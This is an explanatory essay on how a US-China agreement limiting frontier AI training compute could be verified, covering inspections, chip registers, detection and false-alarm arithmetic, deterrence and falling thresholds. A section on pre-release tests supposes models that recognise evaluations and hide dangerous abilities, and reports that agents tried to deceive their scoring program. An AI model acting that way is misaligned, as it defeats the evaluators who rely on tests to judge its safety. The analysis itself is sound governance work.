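The same tools would help with tests before release. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists claims the tools might confirm, including that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo Design builds recomputation tools and has an interest in selling them, but this check is one of the easier ones. If evaluators recorded a hash of the model they tested, inspectors could compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. Any further training would change the hash, so the agreement would have to specify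 which changes require a new test.

### Oversight: inspectors, staff and intelligence

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips against the register, look at how cables connect them and check that nobody has opened the meters. Arms inspectors have done comparable work for decades. The method needs many trained people but no new technology. A visit shows only what is happening on that day, so inspectors would have to leave instruments behind, much as the IAEA leaves seals and cameras.

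People can reveal a secret training run that instruments miss. Such a run needs researchers to design it, technicians to install the chips and someone to pay for the electricity. The most important group may be small. Notes on *Article IX* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as estimating that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the money and chips to build a frontier model. If many of them stopped publishing and attending conferences, other governments might notice. Inspectors could also ask to interview them.

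The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a mechanism alongside software and hardware. This protection is most useful where courts are independent. An engineer who reported a secret military project from the inside would risk prison in either country, and a much wider range of reprisals in China. Inspectors would also learn little from interviewing staff in front of a host-government official.

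National intelligence does not depend on the consent of the country being monitored, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups it separately from methods that need access or special hardware. It includes satellites, intercepted messages and defectors, one of whom finally exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But a government that learns of a secret site from a spy may be unwilling to say so. An agreement would therefore need to let governments request an inspection without presenting all their evidence, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

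Free Times reports that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, recommend at least six layers of verification. Using several layers makes sense because the methods fail in different ways. Someone who fakes the records of a known data centre still has to account for the electricity its meter records, and someone who builds a secret one has to acquire chips and staff without attracting attention. The layers would help less if one weakness, such as a government that controls both the electricity records and the inspectors' movements, defeated several of them at once.

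### Keeping trade and military secrets

Inspectors who can check a training run can also learn much more than whether it complies with a limit. War on the Rocks points out that chip inventories, network connections and usage records could show how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The monitored side would want to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to check for itself what the inspectors had taken away. War on the Rocks calls this "filterability" and says monitoring of frontier computing has not been proven to achieve it against a hostile state.

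Several of the methods above were chosen for this reason. Hashes reveal nothing useful about the data behind them, and a sealed computer can repeat a block of training and report only whether the results match. Between 1996 and 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar instruments for nuclear inspections, which would measure plutonium from weapons inside a closed container but show the inspector only a green or red light. Each side had to be sure that the instruments neither leaked secrets nor gave false readings, and they never entered routine use.

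Military sites hold the most sensitive secrets, but exempting them would create an obvious place to cheat. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, from the same draft treaty, would treat sites differently according to how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are. At a small site, counting the chips might be enough. A military data centre with 2,000 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could confirm the number of chips at intervals without asking what they were computing. This would not work for a large site, or if the military owned many small sites and could connect them.

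War on the Rocks notes that even a sequence of yes-or-no answers could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements. Better AI would help analysts draw such conclusions, including from data the other side handed over years earlier. Reporting totals monthly instead of hourly would reveal less, but would delay the discovery of a violation.

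### Why count computing work instead of abilities

A compute limit controls dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A government might prefer to ban models that can help make a biological weapon, but Belfield objects that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then, someone may have stolen a copy. An inspector can see a large training run while there is still time to stop it.

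Ansari gives three reasons why compute suits regulation better than data, algorithms or finished models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and power. It is excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from those who break the rules. It is quantifiable, so two inspectors with the same records should arrive at about the same number. Evaluators may well disagree about a model's abilities, because the result depends on how hard they tried to elicit them and on whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

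Rules on safety practices are harder still to check. Inspectors can confirm that a company ran a test on a certain date, but not that its staff would have taken a bad result seriously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might rest on international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The paper uses compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety is currently too poorly understood for governments to agree on what such an argument should contain.

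The limit should count all the computing work that went into a model and its predecessors. Otherwise, under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later continue with another 6 × 10^25 without either stage passing the limit. A developer can also improve performance without a training run above the limit, by training a small model on a large one's answers or letting a finished model calculate for longer before it replies. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved.

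The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* also uses a cap on training compute as its example of an agreement, and argues for it mainly on the grounds that each side could confirm that nobody had crossed it. Being easy to check is an advantage, but it is also a reason for caution, because governments may be tempted to limit what is easy to measure and then treat the danger as dealt with.

### A verified halt or an audited process

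The strictest detailed proposal would stop most frontier training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The draft's strictness reflects MIRI's long-held view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction.

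According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it from 10^22 FLOP, and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which explains why the draft could leave smaller groups unmonitored. But a forbidden run lasting 100 days would need only 290 chips and 0.4 MW. The corresponding run in the hypothetical agreement would need a hundred times as many chips. Satellites would not find a site of 290 chips, so the halt would depend on gathering nearly all chips into monitored buildings and on informers who knew about the rest.

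*Article VII* of the draft would allow limits on how fast chips in those data centres exchange data, so that the chips could be used to answer users' questions but not to train a large model together. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative, and reports that companies can already train models of moderate size over ordinary internet connections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) favours combining activity logs, partial recomputation on trusted hardware, and measurements of power and data traffic.

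The draft's restrictions on research would be even harder to verify than those on chips, because a better algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. He also discussed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as ways to enforce the treaty. A state that feared an attack on its data centres would have a reason to hide them, so the threat could deter cheating but also make verification harder.

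A complete shutdown is in one way easier to check than a limit, because inspectors need only confirm that a building is using almost no power. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause agreed today would probably mean turning data centres off, because tools to distinguish permitted work are not ready. In that view, better tools would allow the data centres to operate again. Starting with a shutdown would be very expensive, because many businesses now depend on AI.

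Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Auditors would check whether a developer had followed the required steps instead of holding it to a fixed amount of compute, so they could examine a dangerous model that had used little compute. These rules would also sacrifice far fewer of AI's benefits than a compute limit would.

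However, an audit starts with a company that admits to building a model, so it would not by itself find a secret site. It would also need continuing access, which neither country now requires. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, but no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory during development. Auditors can also follow a process badly, as happened in the certification of the 737 MAX.

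The choice depends partly on the size of the danger. If one unsafe run could end in human extinction, a process that usually works is not good enough, and a halt may be justified. If the likely harms are closer to those of 2026, a halt would give up a great deal to prevent damage that audits and prompt warnings could reduce. The hypothetical agreement is a middle option that leaves this disagreement unresolved, because it would make large runs visible without setting rules for which ones should stop.

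### Could anyone check on China?

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* calls a deal with China to slow AI "unverifiable by its nature". It argues that AI emits no gas for satellites to detect and that inspectors could not do their work in a huge authoritarian country, so only the United States would slow down. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts a milder version of this worry from Vice President JD Vance, who did not know whether the United States would pause over intolerable risks, because China might not.

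Large data centres are visible from space whether or not China agrees to inspections, because a 40 MW site gives off 40 MW of heat and needs large equipment to remove it. A smaller site, or one the state has tried to hide, could escape notice. China also makes its own AI chips, and a register kept in Taiwan and the Netherlands would not include them unless inspectors could also enter Chinese factories.

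China's record gives further reason for doubt. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics accuse Beijing of a long history of dissembling in arms control and military talks. China sent foreign ministry officials instead of technical experts to lead its delegation at AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Testing before release poses a more practical problem because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no Chinese agency has clear authority to evaluate frontier AI.

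But verification is meant for cases where trust is lacking. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it included shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. China has reasons to want checks too, because it cannot see inside American laboratories. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing complains that when an American model is certified as safe, outsiders can hardly tell whether its developer made the assessment. A scholar's article does not bind the Chinese government, but it shows that the demand for proof is not only Western.

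Shih and colleagues look for lessons in past cooperation between the United States and China, and the two countries' record on nuclear work is mixed. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories exchanged ideas on verifying arms control and guarding nuclear material. That programme ended around 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. The two countries later helped replace weapons-grade fuel at Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria. The reactor work involved neither side's military secrets, which probably made it easier to continue.

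It would also matter who builds the instruments. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, Free Times reports. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept an instrument from the other that it could not take apart. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. The Lowy Institute suggests that countries without frontier laboratories, such as Australia, could help because they have no companies to favour, but it concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral.

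The evidence suggests preparing now and imposing strict limits later. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. According to Free Times, the US government maintains that the tools are not yet mature enough for a treaty, and both views may be right. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system, so that inspectors already have some authority and experience when governments decide to close the gaps. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

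No preparation would remove all doubt, so the two governments would still have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they discussed inspections to check the ban. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

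## How much confidence imperfect checks can give

The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year was about how much doubt a treaty could tolerate. American negotiators gave a general answer in the 1980s while working on the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) quotes one of them, Paul Nitze, who called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This standard does not require inspectors to catch every violation, though James Baker, as secretary of state, later added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate risk.

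How large a violation must be to be significant depends on the treaty. Ford, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, points out that China then had some 200–300 nuclear weapons, so secretly producing material for 30 more would not have upset the balance with other nuclear powers. In a world without nuclear weapons, one hidden bomb could be decisive.

The same is true of AI. Under the hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to report and test large training runs, one unreported run would be serious, but both countries would still have frontier systems. If they had stopped frontier training altogether, as MIRI proposes, one secret run might produce the most capable system in the world. A halt therefore needs much better checks than a duty to report.

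Experts can apply the same standard to the same treaty and disagree. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. In *New START Verification*, Thielmann (2010) considered it effectively verifiable, partly because satellites and relations with Russia had improved. DeSutter (2010), formerly the State Department's senior verification official, disagreed in *Verification and the New START Treaty*. She wanted to take account of Russia's record of violations and the difficulty of undoing the damage from another one, and she thought cheating became more dangerous as arsenals shrank. Each side would put identifying marks on its own missiles, which she mocked as "verification by paint, or in a good case, nail polish". A chip register would face the same objection if the host country attached the IDs.

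Thielmann worked for a group that promotes arms control, and DeSutter was speaking at the conservative Heritage Foundation, so neither was neutral. But they disagreed mostly about how much doubt was acceptable, and simple arithmetic can show how much doubt a given set of checks would leave.

### Repeated checks

Suppose that China or the United States is using an undeclared data centre, and that the other country's checks have a 20% chance of finding it each month. The chance that they miss it for twelve months in a row is 0.8^12, so the chance that they find it within a year is

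1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 0.93

A weak check becomes quite strong if inspectors repeat it often enough. This assumes that each month's result is independent of the others, but a site that escapes notice in January may well escape in February for the same reason.

Suppose instead that half of all possible hiding places give a 40% chance of discovery each month, while the other half give no chance at all, perhaps because they are underground and have their own power supply. The average monthly chance is still 20%. Over a year, however, the chance of discovery is only

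0.5 × (1 − 0.6^12) ≈ 0.50

Checking for ten years instead of one would barely improve this figure. Inspectors would gain more by adding a different kind of check, such as interviews with construction workers, which could reveal the underground sites.

### False alarms

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a government is cheating. A check raises an alarm in 90% of cases where there is cheating, but also in 10% of cases where there is none. In 1,000 such cases, 50 governments cheat and 45 of them set off the alarm. Of the 950 honest governments, 95 set it off too. The chance that an alarm is genuine is therefore

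45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

That justifies asking questions, but a government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish an innocent country about two times out of three. The check is more useful for reassurance, because if it raises no alarm, the chance of cheating falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal, provided its errors have different causes. If it also raises an alarm, the chance of cheating rises to 81%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls back to 5%.

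The result also depends on how suspicious a government already was. A government that had put the chance of cheating at 30% instead of 5% would raise its estimate to 79% after the first alarm. So two governments can look at the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about whether a violation is likely. To resolve this, they need a way to get more evidence.

Many arms treaties set up a commission where each side can privately raise doubts about the other's compliance. The United States used several channels, including such a commission, to challenge a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Thielmann credits these efforts with getting the radar dismantled.

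A commission works less well if the accused side only denies the charge. In the INF dispute, the United States said Russia's 9M729 missile could fly farther than the treaty allowed, and Russia denied it. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) suggested that Russia show the missile to American experts, who could examine features that affect its range, such as the size of its fuel tanks, without seeing unrelated secrets. Similarly, a country could respond to an alarm about unusual power use at an AI site by letting inspectors recompute a sample of the site's work.

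### Making cheating unattractive

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it would gain. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, F the penalty for being caught, and p the detection probability. If a government that is caught also loses the gain, cheating is unattractive when

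(1 − p)G < pF, which means F/G > (1 − p)/p

At a detection probability of 30%, the penalty must exceed 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 times the gain.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 |

Ikle distinguished military measures that only restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. If the injured country only catches up, the cheat loses its gain but suffers no penalty. F in the formula is then zero, so cheating is worth trying whenever the chance of detection is below 100%.

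False alarms make deterrence more difficult, because an honest government that expects unfair punishment has less to lose by cheating. If governments punish on an alarm alone and the false alarm rate is f, the condition becomes

F/G > (1 − p)/(p − f)

If checks catch 30% of violators and wrongly accuse 10% of those who comply, the penalty must be 3.5 times the gain from cheating to deter violations, assuming that violators who are caught also lose that gain. If the checks wrongly accused compliant parties as often as they caught violators, no penalty would deter anyone.

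A penalty also deters a government from cheating only if the government expects to suffer it. A working paper from Deep Cuts, an arms control project, describes responses to violations as probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If cheating has a 30% chance of being detected, and a government thinks detection has only a 50% chance of leading to punishment, the penalty must be about 4.7 times the gain from cheating to deter it, even without false alarms.

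Cheating would be easier to deter under the hypothetical agreement than under a halt, because the agreement permits large training runs as long as developers report them. A government that cheated would gain only secrecy and freedom from outside tests, so a moderate penalty, such as losing access to the other country's reports or to advanced chips, might be enough. Under a halt, cheating could give a government a lead that no one else was allowed to challenge. If it believed the lead would be permanent, there might be no realistic penalty that would deter it.

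### Whether there is time to respond

Detection comes in time only if

time to detect + time to agree on the facts + time to respond < breakout time

For an undeclared run, the breakout time is the length of the run. The run of 10^26 FLOP in the previous section lasts 100 days on 29,000 H100 chips. Suppose that after an alarm the accused government has five days to explain, inspectors need five days to arrive and ten to do their work, and the two governments take ten more to decide and act. The response takes 30 days, so the alarm must come by day 70. If inspectors check on days 30 and 60, each time with a 20% chance of success, the chance of a timely alarm is

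1 − 0.8^2 = 36%

The 93% chance of detection within a year is therefore misleading for this run, because most detections in that year would come too late to stop the training.

A cheat could use only 7,900 H100s by spreading the run over a year, but inspectors would then get eleven monthly checks before day 335. If each check had a 20% chance of detecting the run, the chance of a timely alarm would be 91%. A smaller site is harder to spot, though, and if the chance per check fell to 5%, the chance of a timely alarm would be only 43%.

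A 40 MW data centre takes many months to build and equip, so inspectors may find it through satellite images and chip records before training begins. Krasnoyarsk shows why it helps when a violation takes a long time to complete. The United States found the radar by satellite in 1983, and the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989, but the delay did little harm because the radar was still unfinished.

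Thirty days is an optimistic estimate of the response time. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and American officials learned of the Russian violation some time after 2010. The Obama administration first raised it with Russia in 2013 but did not call a meeting of the treaty's special commission until October 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Even if the first complaint came at the end of 2013, a developer could have completed ten consecutive 100-day training runs between the complaint and the commission meeting.

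Late detection is less damaging under the hypothetical agreement than under a halt. If inspectors discover an unreported run after it has finished, evaluators can still test the model before its release. But someone may already have copied the model, or the developer may be using it internally.

### How quickly the threshold falls

If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today will take about 3,200 in two years. The training run will then draw about 4 MW instead of 40.

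Estimates of this rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold for modern models. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Barnett finds estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table applies these rates to the same 100-day run. The last column shows how long it takes before the run needs fewer than 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden sites become much harder to detect below that size.

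| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Time until fewer than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 14,500 | 7,250 | 18 months |
| 3× | 9,700 | 3,200 | 12 months |
| 6× | 4,800 | 800 | 7 months |
| 60× | 480 | 8 | 3 months |

A sixtyfold gain, the top of Barnett's range, would make a compute threshold almost useless within two years. Treating that figure as a forecast would be a mistake, but even at the lower rates a threshold would not stay useful for long.

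Gains in AI training efficiency are difficult to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier one's ability with less training compute, and fits a trend if it finds at least three. It also estimates how much ability improves each year among models trained with similar amounts of compute, and those estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units of ability a year.

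The gains may not be steady either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to the adoption of the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. It also finds that the gain depends on the size of the run. An earlier study put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP it might be only about twentyfold. A threshold that fell by the same fraction every year could be stricter than necessary for several years and then suddenly far too loose.

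AI systems could also speed up the improvement. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI doing more and more of the research that improves AI, while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the need for compute for training and experiments, which might slow progress, so 49% is not an estimate of the real probability. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

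As the threshold falls, finding hidden sites becomes impractical before the other checks do. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known chips to remain workable because inspectors monitor each chip individually, though it becomes more expensive as more sites come under the rules. Tracking new chips also remains feasible as long as only a few companies make them.

Whether a fixed threshold becomes useless depends on its purpose. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and if that growth continues, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will still cover the newest frontier models. But it will miss models trained with less compute that have the abilities that today require 10^26 FLOP. An agreement meant only to warn rivals of each other's next large model can therefore keep the same threshold for longer than one meant to stop a particular ability from spreading.

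### Tests that miss a dangerous ability

The agreement also relies on evaluators to test each model before release. Suppose that one new model in ten has some dangerous ability, and that the tests reveal it in 80% of the models that have it. If the tests raise no false alarms, the chance that a model has the ability after passing them is

0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

Now suppose the tests miss half of the dangerous models they would otherwise catch, because those models recognise the test and behave harmlessly. The tests then catch only 40% of dangerous models, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to about 6%. Evaluators might not notice, because they would see only that more models pass.

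Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to recognise tests, and OpenAI's agents tried to deceive their scoring program. Both findings are reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, though neither shows how often a model hides a dangerous ability.

Tests can also become too easy. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli notes that this length has doubled every four to seven months. In May 2026 METR said that its current tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours, and it put the strongest model it had tested at 16 hours or more. Regulators could not have used that test to enforce a rule that applied once a model could do a week's work.

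*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that replacing outdated tests more quickly is not enough, because developers and models adapt to whatever evaluators measure. It suggests that oversight bodies revise their tests as they use them and learn from how models perform after release. Under the hypothetical agreement, evaluators would therefore need to keep access to a model after it passed. Its developer would have to accept continuing scrutiny, and possibly the withdrawal of a profitable product.

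### Allowing for doubt in the agreement

Governments can allow for uncertainty by leaving a margin. If they think a dangerous ability requires about 10^26 FLOP, they could require reports from 10^25. If efficiency improves threefold a year, this tenfold margin lasts about two years. If it improves sixfold, the margin lasts 15 months. The lower threshold means that more developers must submit reports and tests for models that turn out to be harmless. This is acceptable for a duty to report, but a margin does much more harm in a ban because it also forbids useful models.

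Neither governments nor researchers agree among themselves on where the danger begins. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At a threefold yearly gain, that thousandfold difference equals more than six years of progress.

Because any margin shrinks over time, the agreement would also need a schedule for revising the threshold. It would be safer for the threshold to fall automatically each year unless both governments agreed otherwise, because negotiations by consensus can stall for decades, as those on biological weapons have. The governments could also allow an extra review after a sudden advance. But companies would find it harder to plan, and a government might use each review to reopen parts of the agreement it disliked. If the automatic cut were too large, inspectors would spend their time on trivial training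 runs.

The agreement could also rely on several independent signals, like the six layers that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose. But more signals can mean more false alarms. Suppose two independent checks each have a 30% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate:

| Rule | Detection probability | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either check raises an alarm | 51% | 9.75% |
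| Act only if both raise an alarm | 9% | 0.25% |

Neither rule suits every purpose. An alarm from one check could be enough to start an inquiry, while a penalty could require alarms from both, or one alarm and a failure to explain it. One signal can also make another more useful. Under New START, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its factory. Brookings' *New START and U.S. National Security* explains that such notices helped the United States decide where to point its satellites. Each extra signal for AI would cost money and might expose more trade secrets.

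Finally, the governments could agree in advance on what to do when they are still unsure. If the accused government could not explain an alarm within five days, it might have to either let inspectors visit or switch off the disputed chips until it did. This would give the other side some protection before anyone had proved a violation. An honest government that switched off its chips would lose computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, two weeks without 29,000 chips would cost about $19 million. A government might also make false accusations to slow a rival down. The agreement could limit the number of challenges each year or make the accuser pay if inspectors found nothing, but either rule would also discourage some honest challenges.

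### Act now, or wait for better measurement?

Barnett argues for acting early because some changes would be almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An owner who deleted every copy of a dangerous model would be unable to prove it to anyone else. Governments also can't make developers forget a more efficient training method. Barnett thinks nobody may recognise the point of no return, so governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI before they know whether they will need it.

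*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives a different reason not to wait. Industries have used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation, as in the 1980s debate about fossil fuels. The paper proposes that the first rules should make companies and governments produce the missing evidence. Requiring developers to declare large training runs would do this, because evaluators could compare the compute each developer used with what its model can do. That comparison would give evidence about efficiency, the input on which Tadepalli finds existing estimates disagree most.

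The case for waiting is stronger than this history suggests. Within two years, a ban based on the sixtyfold estimate would have to cover clusters of eight chips, so inspectors would have to police universities and small businesses. If the true rate were twofold, nearly all of that intrusion would be unnecessary. DeSutter also warns of false confidence, as American officials did when they rejected biological inspections. Bad early rules can be hard to remove once a regulator's budget and some companies' profits depend on them.

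How long to wait for better measurements depends on the cost of acting now. Suppose they will be available in three years, and a rule adopted now would cost 5 units a year, or 15 in total. If there is a 2% chance that, without the rule, someone will take an irreversible step in those three years that causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is 20, so it is better to adopt the rule now. If the rule costs 50 a year, it is better to wait. Someone who thinks the loss would be 10,000, or the chance 20%, would adopt even the more expensive rule. People who disagree about a halt mostly disagree about the size and probability of the loss, and better measurements of efficiency would not settle either.

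Reporting large runs, registering new chips and practising inspections are relatively cheap and improve the measurements that critics of early rules want, so they are worth doing under a wide range of beliefs about the danger. But if governments only monitor, they may learn of a dangerous run in time to stop it and have no agreed power to do so. The agreement could let either government demand a short pause in a particular run if tests of the unfinished model or its predecessor revealed a specified danger. This would be far less disruptive than a general halt, but because the tests are unreliable, it would sometimes delay a harmless model and sometimes let a dangerous one through.
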